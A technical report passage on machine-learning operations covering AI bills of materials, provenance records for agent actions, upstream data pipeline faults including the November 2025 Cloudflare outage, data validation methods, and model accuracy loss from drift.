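SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added AI and dataset sections in version 3.0, released in April 2024. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, report that the working group considered 103 fields and kept 36. It made only five mandatory for AI models and six for datasets, because it prioritized adoption over completeness. The group checked the fields against regulations and use cases, and also through interviews with ten practitioners and one industrial case study. This is reasonable evidence that the fields are relevant, but not that suppliers will fill them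 in.

Both formats were changing in 2026. SPDX's *News & Announcements* reported a first test release of version 3.1 in January, which extends the format to hardware, services, safety and operations. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), it also increases the number of ways to describe a relationship between two items from 59 to 76. ISO (2026) was considering version 3.0 as a draft international standard. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a foundation for software security, and its current formal edition is Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected formal approval in December. For agents, the new version separates declared behaviour, such as which tools an agent may call and when a person must approve, from observed behaviour.

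*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how complete such inventories are. The study used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX inventory from the public page of each of 97,940 models, all with more than 100 downloads. The tool scored each inventory from 0 to 100 by how many fields had content. The mean was 54, and no inventory scored above 69.

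Even these scores overstate how complete the inventories are. Every inventory got full marks for the mandatory fields, which mostly identify the document and the model. The fields about the model's training, evaluation and limits were on average only 20% complete. All the inventories had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholders. Only 38,542 inventories, or 39%, listed a dataset. For the other 61%, a user who heard that a dataset was mislabelled could not tell from the inventory whether the model was trained on it.

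The tool recorded only what was on the public page, so some developers may hold better records privately. But it checked only whether a field had content, not whether the content was correct, so the share of inventories with an accurate list of training data could be well below 39%.

### Records of what agents do

A language-model agent needs a longer record than a scoring model because its decision may depend on a prompt, retrieved documents, the output of several tools and its own earlier decisions. Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these logs are usually kept separate from the records of the surrounding work. Its scheme puts both in one PROV graph. The graph represents each call to a language model as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model and generated a response, and it links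 each tool use to the calls that informed it.

They tried the scheme on a planned system for printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so an error can spread through a part with thousands of layers. A user can trace a faulty decision back through the model's response and the physics predictions to the sensor data, and forward to every later result it affected.

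This is close to what the server company needed, but the evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitated the real one. They demonstrated the queries but did not measure how much the recording slowed the system or how many events it missed. The first implementation stored only an agent's name and identifier, which would not be enough to find every action by one faulty version of that agent.

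A long log can be hard to use. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, group an agent's logged steps and connect each of its claims to the actions, files and checks behind it, so that reviewers do not have to reconstruct these links by hand. Such links need care because, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. If an agent drains a server after reading an outdated note, the note caused the action but was not evidence that the server was failing. A log that recorded only causes would make the decision look better justified than it was.

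Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action, and few reports of protecting logs against tampering. Their search was not exhaustive, so they may have missed such work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a broader survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, but mostly through plain logging, which is not enough to undo a mistake. If an agent concludes from the wrong temperatures that one hall runs hot and saves this in its memory, correcting the sensor does not remove the note. Engineers can find the note only if the record links it to the readings. Systems that label how far an agent should trust each input, covered in a later section, need the same links.

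### Unchanged data and true data

All the wrong temperatures in the six-day incident could have carried valid signatures. The collecting program would have signed each one with the right key, the hashes would have matched, and the log would have been intact. These methods reveal changes made after signing, but this error came earlier. The NSA guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits. They give context but do not establish that the content is true. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as a second thermometer, could have exposed the fault.

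*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) points out that a record can contain every step an agent took and still show that the agent acted on stale, missing or contradictory evidence. The paper also warns that detailed records contain more sensitive data and give attackers another target. A company therefore has to protect the record as carefully as the system it describes.

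A supplier's certificate, like a signature, is only as good as the checks behind it. The certificate that the May 2025 guidance recommends covers only *known* compromised material, so a supplier that never looked for any could sign in good faith. The agencies acknowledge that filtering the training data of large models is a best-effort process, and would ideally have suppliers describe their filters and provide test results.

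According to OWASP, a CycloneDX 2.0 inventory will record each claim's author, the method and tool behind it, the degree of confidence and the location of the evidence, and it can include an auditor's finding alongside the supplier's. A buyer could then see that one claim rests on an automated scan and another on an independent test. The inventory would still not reveal an error that neither the supplier nor the auditor thought to check for.

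## Changes in data pipelines that alter a model's inputs

The wrong temperatures in the six-day incident came from a routine update to the program that collected them. Such changes often begin with sensible work on a database, sensor or logging program by someone who doesn't know that a model depends on it. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a study of data checks at Meta, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain that many large companies keep the pipelines that produce features separate from the models that use them. Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of features, and on almost any day a bug outside the model developers' control has corrupted a few of them.

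### Common upstream changes

A change of units, such as the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, shifts every value at once and is fairly easy to notice. A renamed field can do more damage. Suppose a new version of a disk-monitoring program renames "read_errors" to "read_error_count", but the pipeline still looks for the old name. If the pipeline stops with an error, engineers will probably fix the problem within hours. But many pipelines fill in a default for missing values, often zero, and keep running. Every disk in the company then appears to have no read errors, and the model stops flagging failing disks.

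*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists renamed, dropped, added and retyped columns among the recurring causes of pipeline failure, and says the owners of a source frequently make these changes without notice. Few companies enforce data contracts, in which the owner of a source promises its users not to change the format unannounced. Retyping a column can mean, for example, that its numbers become text. Text sorting puts "10" before "9", so a rule that picks out the hottest servers may pick the wrong ones. Errors in converting types between components made up 5.3% of the 150 production incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which covers systems that combine several AI components.

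Default values also cause trouble when nothing has been renamed. A server that is about to fail may stop reporting, and if the pipeline records its missing error count as zero, the server looks like one of the healthiest. Shankar and colleagues describe logging faults that turn a feature into −1 until someone repairs them. An engineer would recognise −1 as a code for "unknown", but a model treats it like any other number.

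Duplicate readings often come from retries. A program that collects readings may send them again if it gets no confirmation, which doubles the value of a feature that counts errors per day.

Late data are harder to spot because every value was once correct. If a nightly job fails and the feature table keeps yesterday's contents, the model scores servers using data that are a day old. The engineers interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) said they use the age of a table to trace bad predictions to a missed update. They also said that mistakes in data transformation code, such as a filter that removes too much or a join on the wrong condition, often go unnoticed for long periods.

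A field's meaning can change while its name, type and unit stay the same. For example, a counter that used to record all errors since a disk's installation might begin resetting to zero at every restart, which would make an old disk's values look like a new disk's.

A feature can also differ between training and use from the first day, a fault known as training-serving skew. Developers often rescale a feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If temperatures in the training data average 61°C with a standard deviation of 8, a server at 77°C gets a value of 2. If the live program instead uses the 69°C average of one hot hall, with the same standard deviation, the server gets a value of 1 and seems much less worrying. The training and live programs both work as their developers intended, and neither produces an error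 message.

*Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), lecture notes for a Stanford course, warns that internal errors like these cause a large share of the apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* points out that symptoms tend to appear several steps after the cause. The team that notices a problem is therefore often not the team that created it.

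### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

An upstream change caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day it happened.

Cloudflare's bot-scoring model relies on a feature file, which lists the traits of a request that the model considers. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new version, and Cloudflare sent it to all the machines in its network. The company wanted this speed because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

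The database, ClickHouse, spreads its tables over many machines. Users query combined tables in a database called "default", which draw on underlying tables in another called "r0". At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a permissions change as part of a project to run queries under each user's own account instead of a shared one. The project was meant to apply limits more precisely and keep one user's bad query from affecting others. Users already had indirect access to the tables in r0, and the change also let them see descriptions of those tables.

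The program that built the feature file queried the name and type of every column in a table called "http_requests_features" without specifying a database. This had made no difference while only the descriptions in "default" were visible. After the change, the query also returned the columns in r0, so the file contained many duplicate features.

To run faster, the bot-management software reserves memory in advance for at most 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60, but the faulty file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the new permissions more than doubled the number of rows the query returned. But doubling 60 gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not fully explain how the number passed 200.

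The effect on customers depended on their version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles visitors' requests. The new version, FL2, checked the number of features but could not handle a failed check, so it crashed and visitors received an error page. The old version, FL, kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked low scores turned away many people. Customers on FL whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

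A crash on this scale is obvious within minutes. If the zeros had been the only symptom, they could have lasted longer, because they had the same effect on a customer's rule as a sudden wave of bots. Bot scores normally run from 1 to 99, so a simple check for impossible scores would have caught the zeros, but a rule that blocks every request scoring below 30 also blocks one scoring zero, without raising an error.

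The failures were also intermittent at first. The permissions change reached the database machines gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on a machine that already had the change. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected a DDoS attack, since there had recently been a series of very large ones. Cloudflare's status page, which other companies host, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Once every database machine had the change, the failure became constant.

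Cloudflare puts the start of significant failures at 11:20 in its text, but its timeline lists the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The engineers first worked on Workers KV, a storage service whose high error rate was the earliest symptom they saw. At 13:05 they switched it and Access, a login service, to an older version of the proxy, where the fault did less harm. By 13:37, more than two hours after the test detected the problem, they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 an earlier, good file was in place worldwide. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

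Engineers who investigate a fault usually look for recent changes that coincide with it, according to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. Here the connection may have been harder to see because the change preceded the errors by 15 or 23 minutes, depending on which start time is used, and affected a database rather than the proxy that was failing. Cloudflare's diagnostic tools slowed the network further by attaching extra information to each error, which used a lot of processing power.

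### Data validation step by step

Data validation means automatically checking each batch of data before a model trains on it or uses it. The company with 10,000 servers, whose feature table has one row per server per day, could validate its data as follows.

1. **Infer a schema.** A program examines past batches that engineers believe to be sound and drafts a schema, which describes a valid batch. The schema covers the columns, their types, the normal range of each value and the share of values that may be missing. An engineer then corrects the draft, because a schema based on faulty data would accept the same faults later.
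2. **Check the structure.** Every expected column must be present once and have the right type. A renamed or retyped column fails here.
3. **Check the values.** Temperatures must lie between 10 and 100°C, and each server may appear only once.
4. **Check the completeness, size and age.** At least 98% of temperatures must be present, the table must have between 9,900 and 10,100 rows, and the newest reading must be less than ten minutes old.
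5. **Compare with earlier batches.** The program calculates statistics such as the average of each column and compares them with recent days.
6. **Pass, quarantine or block.** If only a few rows are bad, the program can quarantine them, which means setting them aside for inspection, and use the rest. If the whole batch looks wrong, it blocks the batch, keeps the last good version in use and alerts an engineer.

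A common fault is for the pipeline to replace missing values with zeros before validation, so that the completeness check passes even though data is missing. The program therefore has to check the data before it fills any gaps, or at least record which values it filled.

Shankar and colleagues give a typical rule for comparing a new batch with earlier ones. The program averages a statistic over the past seven days and allows the new value to differ from that average by a set number of standard deviations, such as three.

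Suppose the average temperature of all 10,000 servers has stayed close to 61°C for a week, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A switch to Fahrenheit would move the average to about 142 and fail both this comparison and the range check. The eight-degree fault would pass the range check, since most of the wrong temperatures are still plausible. Because it affects only 2,000 servers, it raises the overall average by 1.6 degrees, or 3.2 standard deviations, which is just enough to fail the comparison. If the standard deviation were 0.6 degrees, the same fault would amount to 2.7 standard deviations and pass. A separate comparison for each hall would be much more sensitive, because the fault raises the affected hall's average by the full eight degrees.

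A check that compares each batch with earlier ones may catch a repeated fault only on the first day. If the first faulty batch stays in the history, it raises both the average and the standard deviation, so the same error on the second day is less than two standard deviations from the average. Blocked batches therefore need to stay out of later comparisons as well as the model.

### Which checks would have stopped the Cloudflare file

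Judging by Cloudflare's description of the file, some of the most common checks would have accepted it.

| Check before publication | Result for the faulty file |
|---|---|
| Each entry has a name and a valid type | Pass |
| No values are missing | Pass |
| The file is recent | Pass |
| Each feature appears only once | Fail, because of the duplicates |
| The number of features is at most 200 | Fail |
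| The number of features is close to that of the last good file | Fail, because it rose from about 60 to more than 200 |
| A test copy of the FL2 proxy can load the file | Fail, because the proxy crashes |

The engineers who wrote the query had assumed that it would return columns from only one database, so they had little reason to check for duplicates before duplicates caused the outage. The comparison with the last good file and the test load have the advantage that neither requires anyone to predict the particular fault. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on reliable machine learning that Underwood co-wrote, recommends similar checks for new models, to confirm that they have the expected size and load without errors. People can run both checks without understanding what is inside the model.

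Cloudflare's proxy checked that the file had no more than 200 features, but only after the file had reached the whole network, and a failed check crashed the proxy. Applying the same limit before publication could have rejected the file and left the previous one in use. Bot scoring would then have missed some new bots for a few hours because its file was slightly out of date, but this would have done much less harm than the outage.

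Martin Greenfield, head of the monitoring company Quod Orbis, made a similar criticism in Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*, arguing that automatic checks on configurations before they go live were clearly missing. Greenfield's company sells continuous monitoring, but Cloudflare's plans point the same way. It promised to check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as it checks files from users. The company had apparently trusted the file more because it came from its own systems. Cloudflare also planned more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network, and a review of how each part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong. (Sending the file to a few machines before the rest would have been another protection, which a later section covers.)

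### The problem of false alarms

A dataset with thousands of changing features is harder to validate than a list of 60 features. Shankar and colleagues describe a dilemma at Meta, which retrains models every few hours or days. If validation blocks too many batches, the models in use become stale, but if it blocks too few, Meta deploys broken models.

Testing each new model before release does not solve the problem of faulty data, because the test examples usually come from the same batch as the training examples. Repairing the source can then cause a second drop in accuracy. Shankar and colleagues imagine a release of the Facebook app with broken sound. Models that retrain during the fault learn from corrupted audio features, and when engineers fix the sound, the features change again and no longer match the data the models were trained on.

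Google had an influential data validation system by 2019. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argued that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, and that companies should treat data as an important production asset. According to Shankar and colleagues, Google's system checked each record against a schema of types and loose limits, and measured how far the distribution of each feature had shifted. The Google and Meta teams both found that alerts on large shifts produced too many false alarms, especially in datasets with many features.

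*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes Amazon's tools for profiling a large dataset and automatically suggesting constraints, so that users don't have to write every rule themselves. Shankar and colleagues still considered this kind of system impractical for Meta, because engineers had to specify and tune constraints for features created by other people, who had often left the team.

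Meta had already tried a simpler approach, encouraging engineers to set an alert for whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. The alerts produced so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took months, and they eventually abandoned the method.

The number of features largely explains this outcome. A normally distributed statistic falls more than three standard deviations from its mean about 0.27% of the time. With an alarm set at that threshold and checked once a day, one feature produces about one false alarm a year, and 20,000 features produce about 54 a day. The problem is worse with real data because holidays and weekends change people's behaviour, and because related features tend to trigger alarms together.

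Shankar and colleagues designed a method called GATE to reduce these alarms. It summarises each day's data with six statistics per feature, including the average, the share of missing values and the number of different values. It expresses each statistic as a distance from its recent average, groups features that tend to move together, and averages the distances within each group. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days that had no known faults, and raises an alert if even those are very different. A quiet Sunday that resembles earlier Sundays therefore need not raise an alert just because it differs from Saturday.

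They also redefined a fault. A day's data counted as corrupted only if a model trained on it performed noticeably worse the next day. An alert about a broken feature that the model hardly uses would therefore be a false alarm.

The team tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each with about a month of data and at least 20,000 features. They set every method to catch 90% of the corrupted days and measured its precision, the share of alerts that were correct. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method in one dataset and 1.3 times in the other, or 2.1 times overall. In the second dataset, where about half the days were corrupted, the earlier method scored slightly higher on a measure that covers all alert thresholds.

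These results rest on few cases. Only about five to ten days in the first dataset (17% to 33%) were corrupted, depending on how severe a fault had to be to count. Both datasets come from one company and one summer. GATE needs at least a week of history before its alerts are useful, so it offers little protection to a new pipeline.

GATE's grouping of features also helped engineers find causes. In one incident, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in a model's performance. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one odd statistic. Many features in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual were related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

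Later work has tried to make validation more precise. *Automated Data Quality Validation in an End-to-End GNN Framework* (2025) argues that an earlier method, which compares summary statistics, misses hidden errors and cannot identify the bad samples. It proposes a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between items. Such a model might detect, for example, a server reporting a full workload and a very low temperature at the same time, when either reading alone would be normal. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) starts from the idea that the same fault can be harmless for one use and serious for another, and aims to help users create tests for their particular task.

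Practice seems to have changed less. The engineers interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how teams turn prototypes into working systems, still write automated tests for basic expectations, such as a limit on missing values. They also generate artificial data to test their code, but say that it cannot reproduce the scale and distributions of real data. Two of them test models on samples that shift from week to week, to imitate changes in production. In their experience, no test before deployment fully replaces checking the model on live traffic.

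The faster data lose their value, the less strict the checks should be. The server company can safely block a suspicious feature table and use yesterday's model for another day. A list of addresses currently attacking a network may be useless after an hour, so blocking it because of a false alarm could do as much damage as letting through a few wrong entries.

### How many failures are specific to machine learning

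Most of the faults described so far would also disrupt a program with no model in it. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined how common such faults are in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems, they classified each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning and whether it had to do with sharing the work across many machines. Most outages did not centre on machine learning and were more closely related to the distribution of the work.

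*Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by a Google colleague (McGlohon, 2021), reports that 30% of the outages in the study were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. These percentages come from two separate classifications, so an outage could count in both, and the percentages need not add up to 100. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* reports that 60 of 96 failures, or about 63%, were not directly related to machine learning. That leaves about 37% that were, compared with McGlohon's 30%, perhaps because "inherent to" is a stricter test than "directly related to". By either figure, a clear majority had other causes.

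A fault with an ordinary cause can still damage a model's predictions. The lecture notes list data joined incorrectly from several sources among the failures not directly related to machine learning. Someone who knows nothing about models could cause or fix a wrong join, but until it is fixed, the model receives wrong inputs. The study therefore supports spending effort on ordinary data engineering and does not suggest that bad inputs are rare.

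A study of outages also misses the failures that nobody noticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents (53%) as silent. Infrastructure failures, which tend to set off ordinary error alerts, were all detected immediately or after a delay. The sample is small and leans towards incidents that caused serious harm. But if machine-learning faults are more often silent in Google's pipeline too, their true share is higher than 30%.

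The shares also depend on how researchers classify incidents with several causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), for instance, assigned each such incident to the cause that appeared first in its summary.

Newer evidence is broadly similar for systems built around language models. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, 81 of the 150 incidents concerned tools, the coordination of steps or the integration of components. Another 38 concerned information retrieval, and 31 concerned text that models generated. Some of the tool failures may have been the model's own mistakes, so the 81 may not all be ordinary software faults. The incidents came from open-source projects and companies' own reports. The study left out most failures of outside services such as cloud providers, and including them would have raised the share of ordinary causes.

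*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed practitioners, whose most frequent issues were poor model outputs due to drift, bad data such as values in the wrong format, and cases the model had never seen. These answers differ from the Google study's findings but need not contradict them, because practitioners were asked what problems they encounter, while Papasian and Underwood looked for causes. For example, an engineer whose model receives a badly joined table will first notice that its predictions have become worse.

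## How models lose accuracy as conditions change

Once engineers fix a wrong join or a renamed field, the model's inputs return to normal. But a model can also lose accuracy while every pipeline works correctly, because the machines, the users or the attackers have changed since it was trained.

### A formal definition of drift

Let x stand for a server's features, such as its temperature and error counts. Let y stand for the outcome, which is either that the server soon fails or that it stays healthy. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

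P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each set of readings is. P(y | x) is the probability of each outcome for a server with given readings, which the model is trained to estimate. Drift means that their product, P(x, y), differs between two periods, so P(x), P(y | x) or both have changed.

In pure input drift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, as with the newer servers that normally run hotter. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, as when an update let servers recover from memory errors that used to precede crashes. A model then makes mistakes even if it had learned the old relation perfectly. P(x) and P(y | x) can also change at the same time.

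A change in how common each outcome is becomes clearer with the opposite split, P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). Here P(y) is the share of servers that are about to fail, and P(x | y) describes the typical readings of failing and healthy servers. Suppose that failures become rarer but have the same symptoms as before. Then P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. By Bayes' rule,

P(fail | x) = P(x | fail) P(fail) / P(x)

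so the risk falls for every set of readings. Strictly speaking this is concept drift too, but the model doesn't have to learn new symptoms. It is enough to scale down its risk estimates.

Failure rates can change substantially over time. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, examined three years of public data from Backblaze, a cloud storage company. The share of disks that developed new errors within a week fell from 0.19% in the first month of 2015 to 0.01% in the 16th month, then rose to about 0.09% by the end of 2017. If machines failed at these rates, and a model caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 0.5% of healthy machines, about 23% of its flags would be correct at the highest failure rate but fewer than 2% at the lowest, even though the model was just as good at recognising failing and healthy machines.

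The terms vary between fields. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) lists covariate shift, data drift and feature drift as names for a change in P(x) alone. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) calls this "virtual" drift and a change in P(y | x) "real" drift. Studies rarely separate the two kinds of change, because measuring P(y | x) requires true outcomes from before and after the change.

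### New firmware in the server example

Suppose the server company installs new firmware that runs the fans more slowly to save power. Healthy servers now report higher temperatures. Failing servers look the same as before, because their fans still run at full speed. The model has learned that heat often precedes failure, so it wrongly flags 5% of healthy servers, up from 0.5%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
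|---|---|---|
| Failing servers flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Healthy servers flagged, out of 9,980 | 50 | 499 |
| Servers drained per day | 66 | 515 |
| Share of failures caught (recall) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 24% | 3% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 95.0% |

The firmware has caused both input drift and concept drift. P(x) has changed, because 5.15% of servers now have readings that trigger a flag, up from 0.66%. P(y | x) has changed, because the risk of failure among servers with such readings has fallen from 24% to 3%. The risk among unflagged servers is still about 0.04%, so the change is concentrated in the readings that the draining program acts on. P(y) has not changed, since 20 servers in 10,000 are still about to fail.

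Recall stays at 80% because its calculation leaves out healthy servers. A team might well monitor recall because it most wants to avoid unexpected failures, but it would see no change while needless drains rose tenfold. If technicians take two days to check a drained server and return it to service, about 1,030 servers are out of use at any time, up from about 130.

ROC AUC, another common measure, would also make the damage look slight, since it falls only from 0.898 to 0.875 here. It is the probability that a model ranks a random failing server above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model that outputs only yes or no, it equals the average of recall and the share of healthy servers that the model correctly does not flag.

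### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The same firmware would cause sudden drift if the company installed it everywhere overnight, and gradual drift if it updated a few racks each week. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds in one cellular network. The team's data start in January 2018 and were later extended to March 2022. They cover up to 898 base stations in and around a large US city, with 224 daily measurements for each station. The team trained models on 90 days of data up to July 2018 and then left them unchanged. The models forecast 180 days ahead because the operator needs at least that long to plan and add capacity.

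Error in this study is the typical size of a miss as a fraction of the full range of values, with large misses weighted heavily. An error below 0.1 counts as very good. One model's forecasts of download volume had an average error of 0.116 and stayed below 0.1 on 473 days of a test of about three years. The error jumped in April 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, and returned to normal later that year. It rose again from March 2021, more slowly, and peaked around January 2022. The pattern was the same for four types of model and for training periods from one week to one year, so the cause was probably a change in the network and its users, not a weakness of one model.

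During the lockdown, the model overestimated demand at busy stations, probably because people at home used broadband instead of the mobile network. It overestimated again from October 2021. An operator that relied on these forecasts could have paid for capacity it didn't need.

By early 2022, some stations carried more traffic than any in the training data, and the model's errors there were high, as expected after input drift. But errors had also grown at some traffic levels that the training data covered, and were nearly six times as high as over the whole test period. This suggests that the relation between past and future traffic had changed too. The worst errors were mostly in the suburbs. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) likewise points out that drift can affect particular cells or travel routes while the network-wide distribution looks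 stable.

The lockdowns also upset forecasts of electricity demand, which grid operators use to plan how much power to produce. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model that their employer, the French electricity company EDF, used as its main forecasting tool. The model adds up the effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39% in the months before the lockdown, 4.83% in the first month and 3.12% from mid-April to early June. In practice, experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

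This was mostly concept drift. With businesses closed, electricity demand on a Monday in March was lower than on a March Monday with the same temperature a year earlier. Even with the previous day's demand as an input, the model kept predicting too much, because it had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next. During lockdown, demand on every day came to resemble a Saturday's. Obst and colleagues tried forecasting each day as if it were a Saturday, but those forecasts were too low, and the error in the first month was even higher, at 6.09%. They used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so these figures exclude the weather forecast error that a grid operator would face.

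Earlier conditions can also recur, as when traffic follows a weekly cycle or returns to normal after a crisis, so an old model may become useful again. Lyu, Li and colleagues point out in *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) that companies that regularly retrain their models discard many that might do well later.

A model's age does not reliably indicate how much accuracy it has lost. In the Backblaze data, Lyu and colleagues found that months far apart differed more in their failure rates than neighbouring months did. In data on computing jobs at Google, however, two neighbouring days could differ substantially while days 1 and 26 were almost alike.

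### Losses in data-centre failure prediction

Lyu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy failure prediction models lose when nobody updates them. They used three public datasets:

- Backblaze's disk records from 2015 to 2017
- 29 days of jobs on about 12,000 Google machines in 2011
- two months of jobs on a cluster of about 1,800 Alibaba machines in 2020

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the first half of the period and applied it unchanged to the second half. For comparison, they retrained a second model on recent data monthly for Backblaze, daily for Google and weekly for Alibaba. They repeated each test 100 times with several types of model, including random forests and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

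| Prediction | Type of model | ROC AUC, never updated | ROC AUC, regularly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk errors, Backblaze | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Disk errors, Backblaze | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Job failures, Google | Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Job failures, Google | Random forest | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Job failures, Alibaba | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.55 |
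| Job failures, Alibaba | Random forest | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The difference between the last two columns is the loss that updating would have prevented. It does not include any loss that the retrained models suffered as well. (A later section covers what retraining gains and what can go wrong with it.)

Logistic regression lost the most accuracy on the disk data. One likely reason is that a shift in one feature changes the weighted sum for every disk, whereas a decision tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold. On the Alibaba data, the random forest lost more, but logistic regression had little accuracy to lose because it was barely better than guessing.

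A loss of 0.04 in ROC AUC can be serious. In the firmware example, a loss of about 0.02 accompanied a fall in precision from 24% to 3%. ROC AUC does not depend on how rare failures are, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how many needless drains to expect.

A more recent study, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025), found a similar loss on the Alibaba data. It repeated the test with 30 random seeds, and the unchanged random forest scored at least 4% below most of the updated versions. The study lists user workloads, software and hardware updates, and changes to features as possible causes of drift in such systems. It used the same three datasets as Lyu's team and describes them as the only public ones for building such models. The data are therefore older than the study, and none come from the AI clusters of 2026.

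### Losses in malware and intrusion detection

Security models face people who change their methods to avoid detection. *AnoShift* (2022) documented how network traffic changed over more than ten years and introduced a test that compares a model's results on periods close to and far from its training period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, applied the same idea to more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products had flagged it and as benign if none had, and they left out apps flagged by one to three. Detectors in use also encounter those uncertain cases, so they might do worse than in this test.

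They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. On apps from held-out months in those years, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.97 and missed about 2% of the malware. On apps from 2016 and 2017, its F1 fell to 0.59 and it missed 51% of the malware. On apps from 2018 to 2025, its F1 was 0.47 and it missed 64%. The share of benign apps that it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a company that judged it by complaints about wrongly blocked apps would have thought it was improving. In the firmware example, by contrast, false alarms rose sharply and misses did not change.

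F1 declined unevenly, falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and falling again between 2023 and 2024. Part of this pattern may come from the dataset, because F1 tends to fall when malware is rarer, and the dataset contains relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards. But the share of malware missed does not depend on how common malware is, so most of the overall decline is real.

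*Moirae* (2026) and *MARD* (2026) both tested an older detector, CL-Malware, on apps from 2017 to 2021. In *Moirae*, its accuracy fell from 92% on the 2017 apps to 62% on the 2021 apps. In *MARD*, its accuracy on the 2021 apps was 71%. The gap between the two 2021 figures indicates how much such results depend on the choice of apps and the test set-up. CL-Malware can update itself with new examples, but according to *MARD*, it did not keep up with the changes in Android after 2020.

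An intrusion detector can fail within days if a new kind of attack appears. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes detectors trained on traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday's, which contained two types of attack only partly represented earlier in the week. The best detector caught 28% of the attacks. Another caught 8% but had an F1 score of about 0.51, because it labeled almost everything benign and this version of F1 averages the results for attacks and benign traffic. A third caught almost no attacks and raised false alarms on 2.4% of benign traffic, but still scored 0.43.

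### Why some old models hold up

In 13 replays of network traffic in its original order, *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) found no case where leaving a detector unchanged beat always updating it. But an unchanged model sometimes loses very little accuracy.

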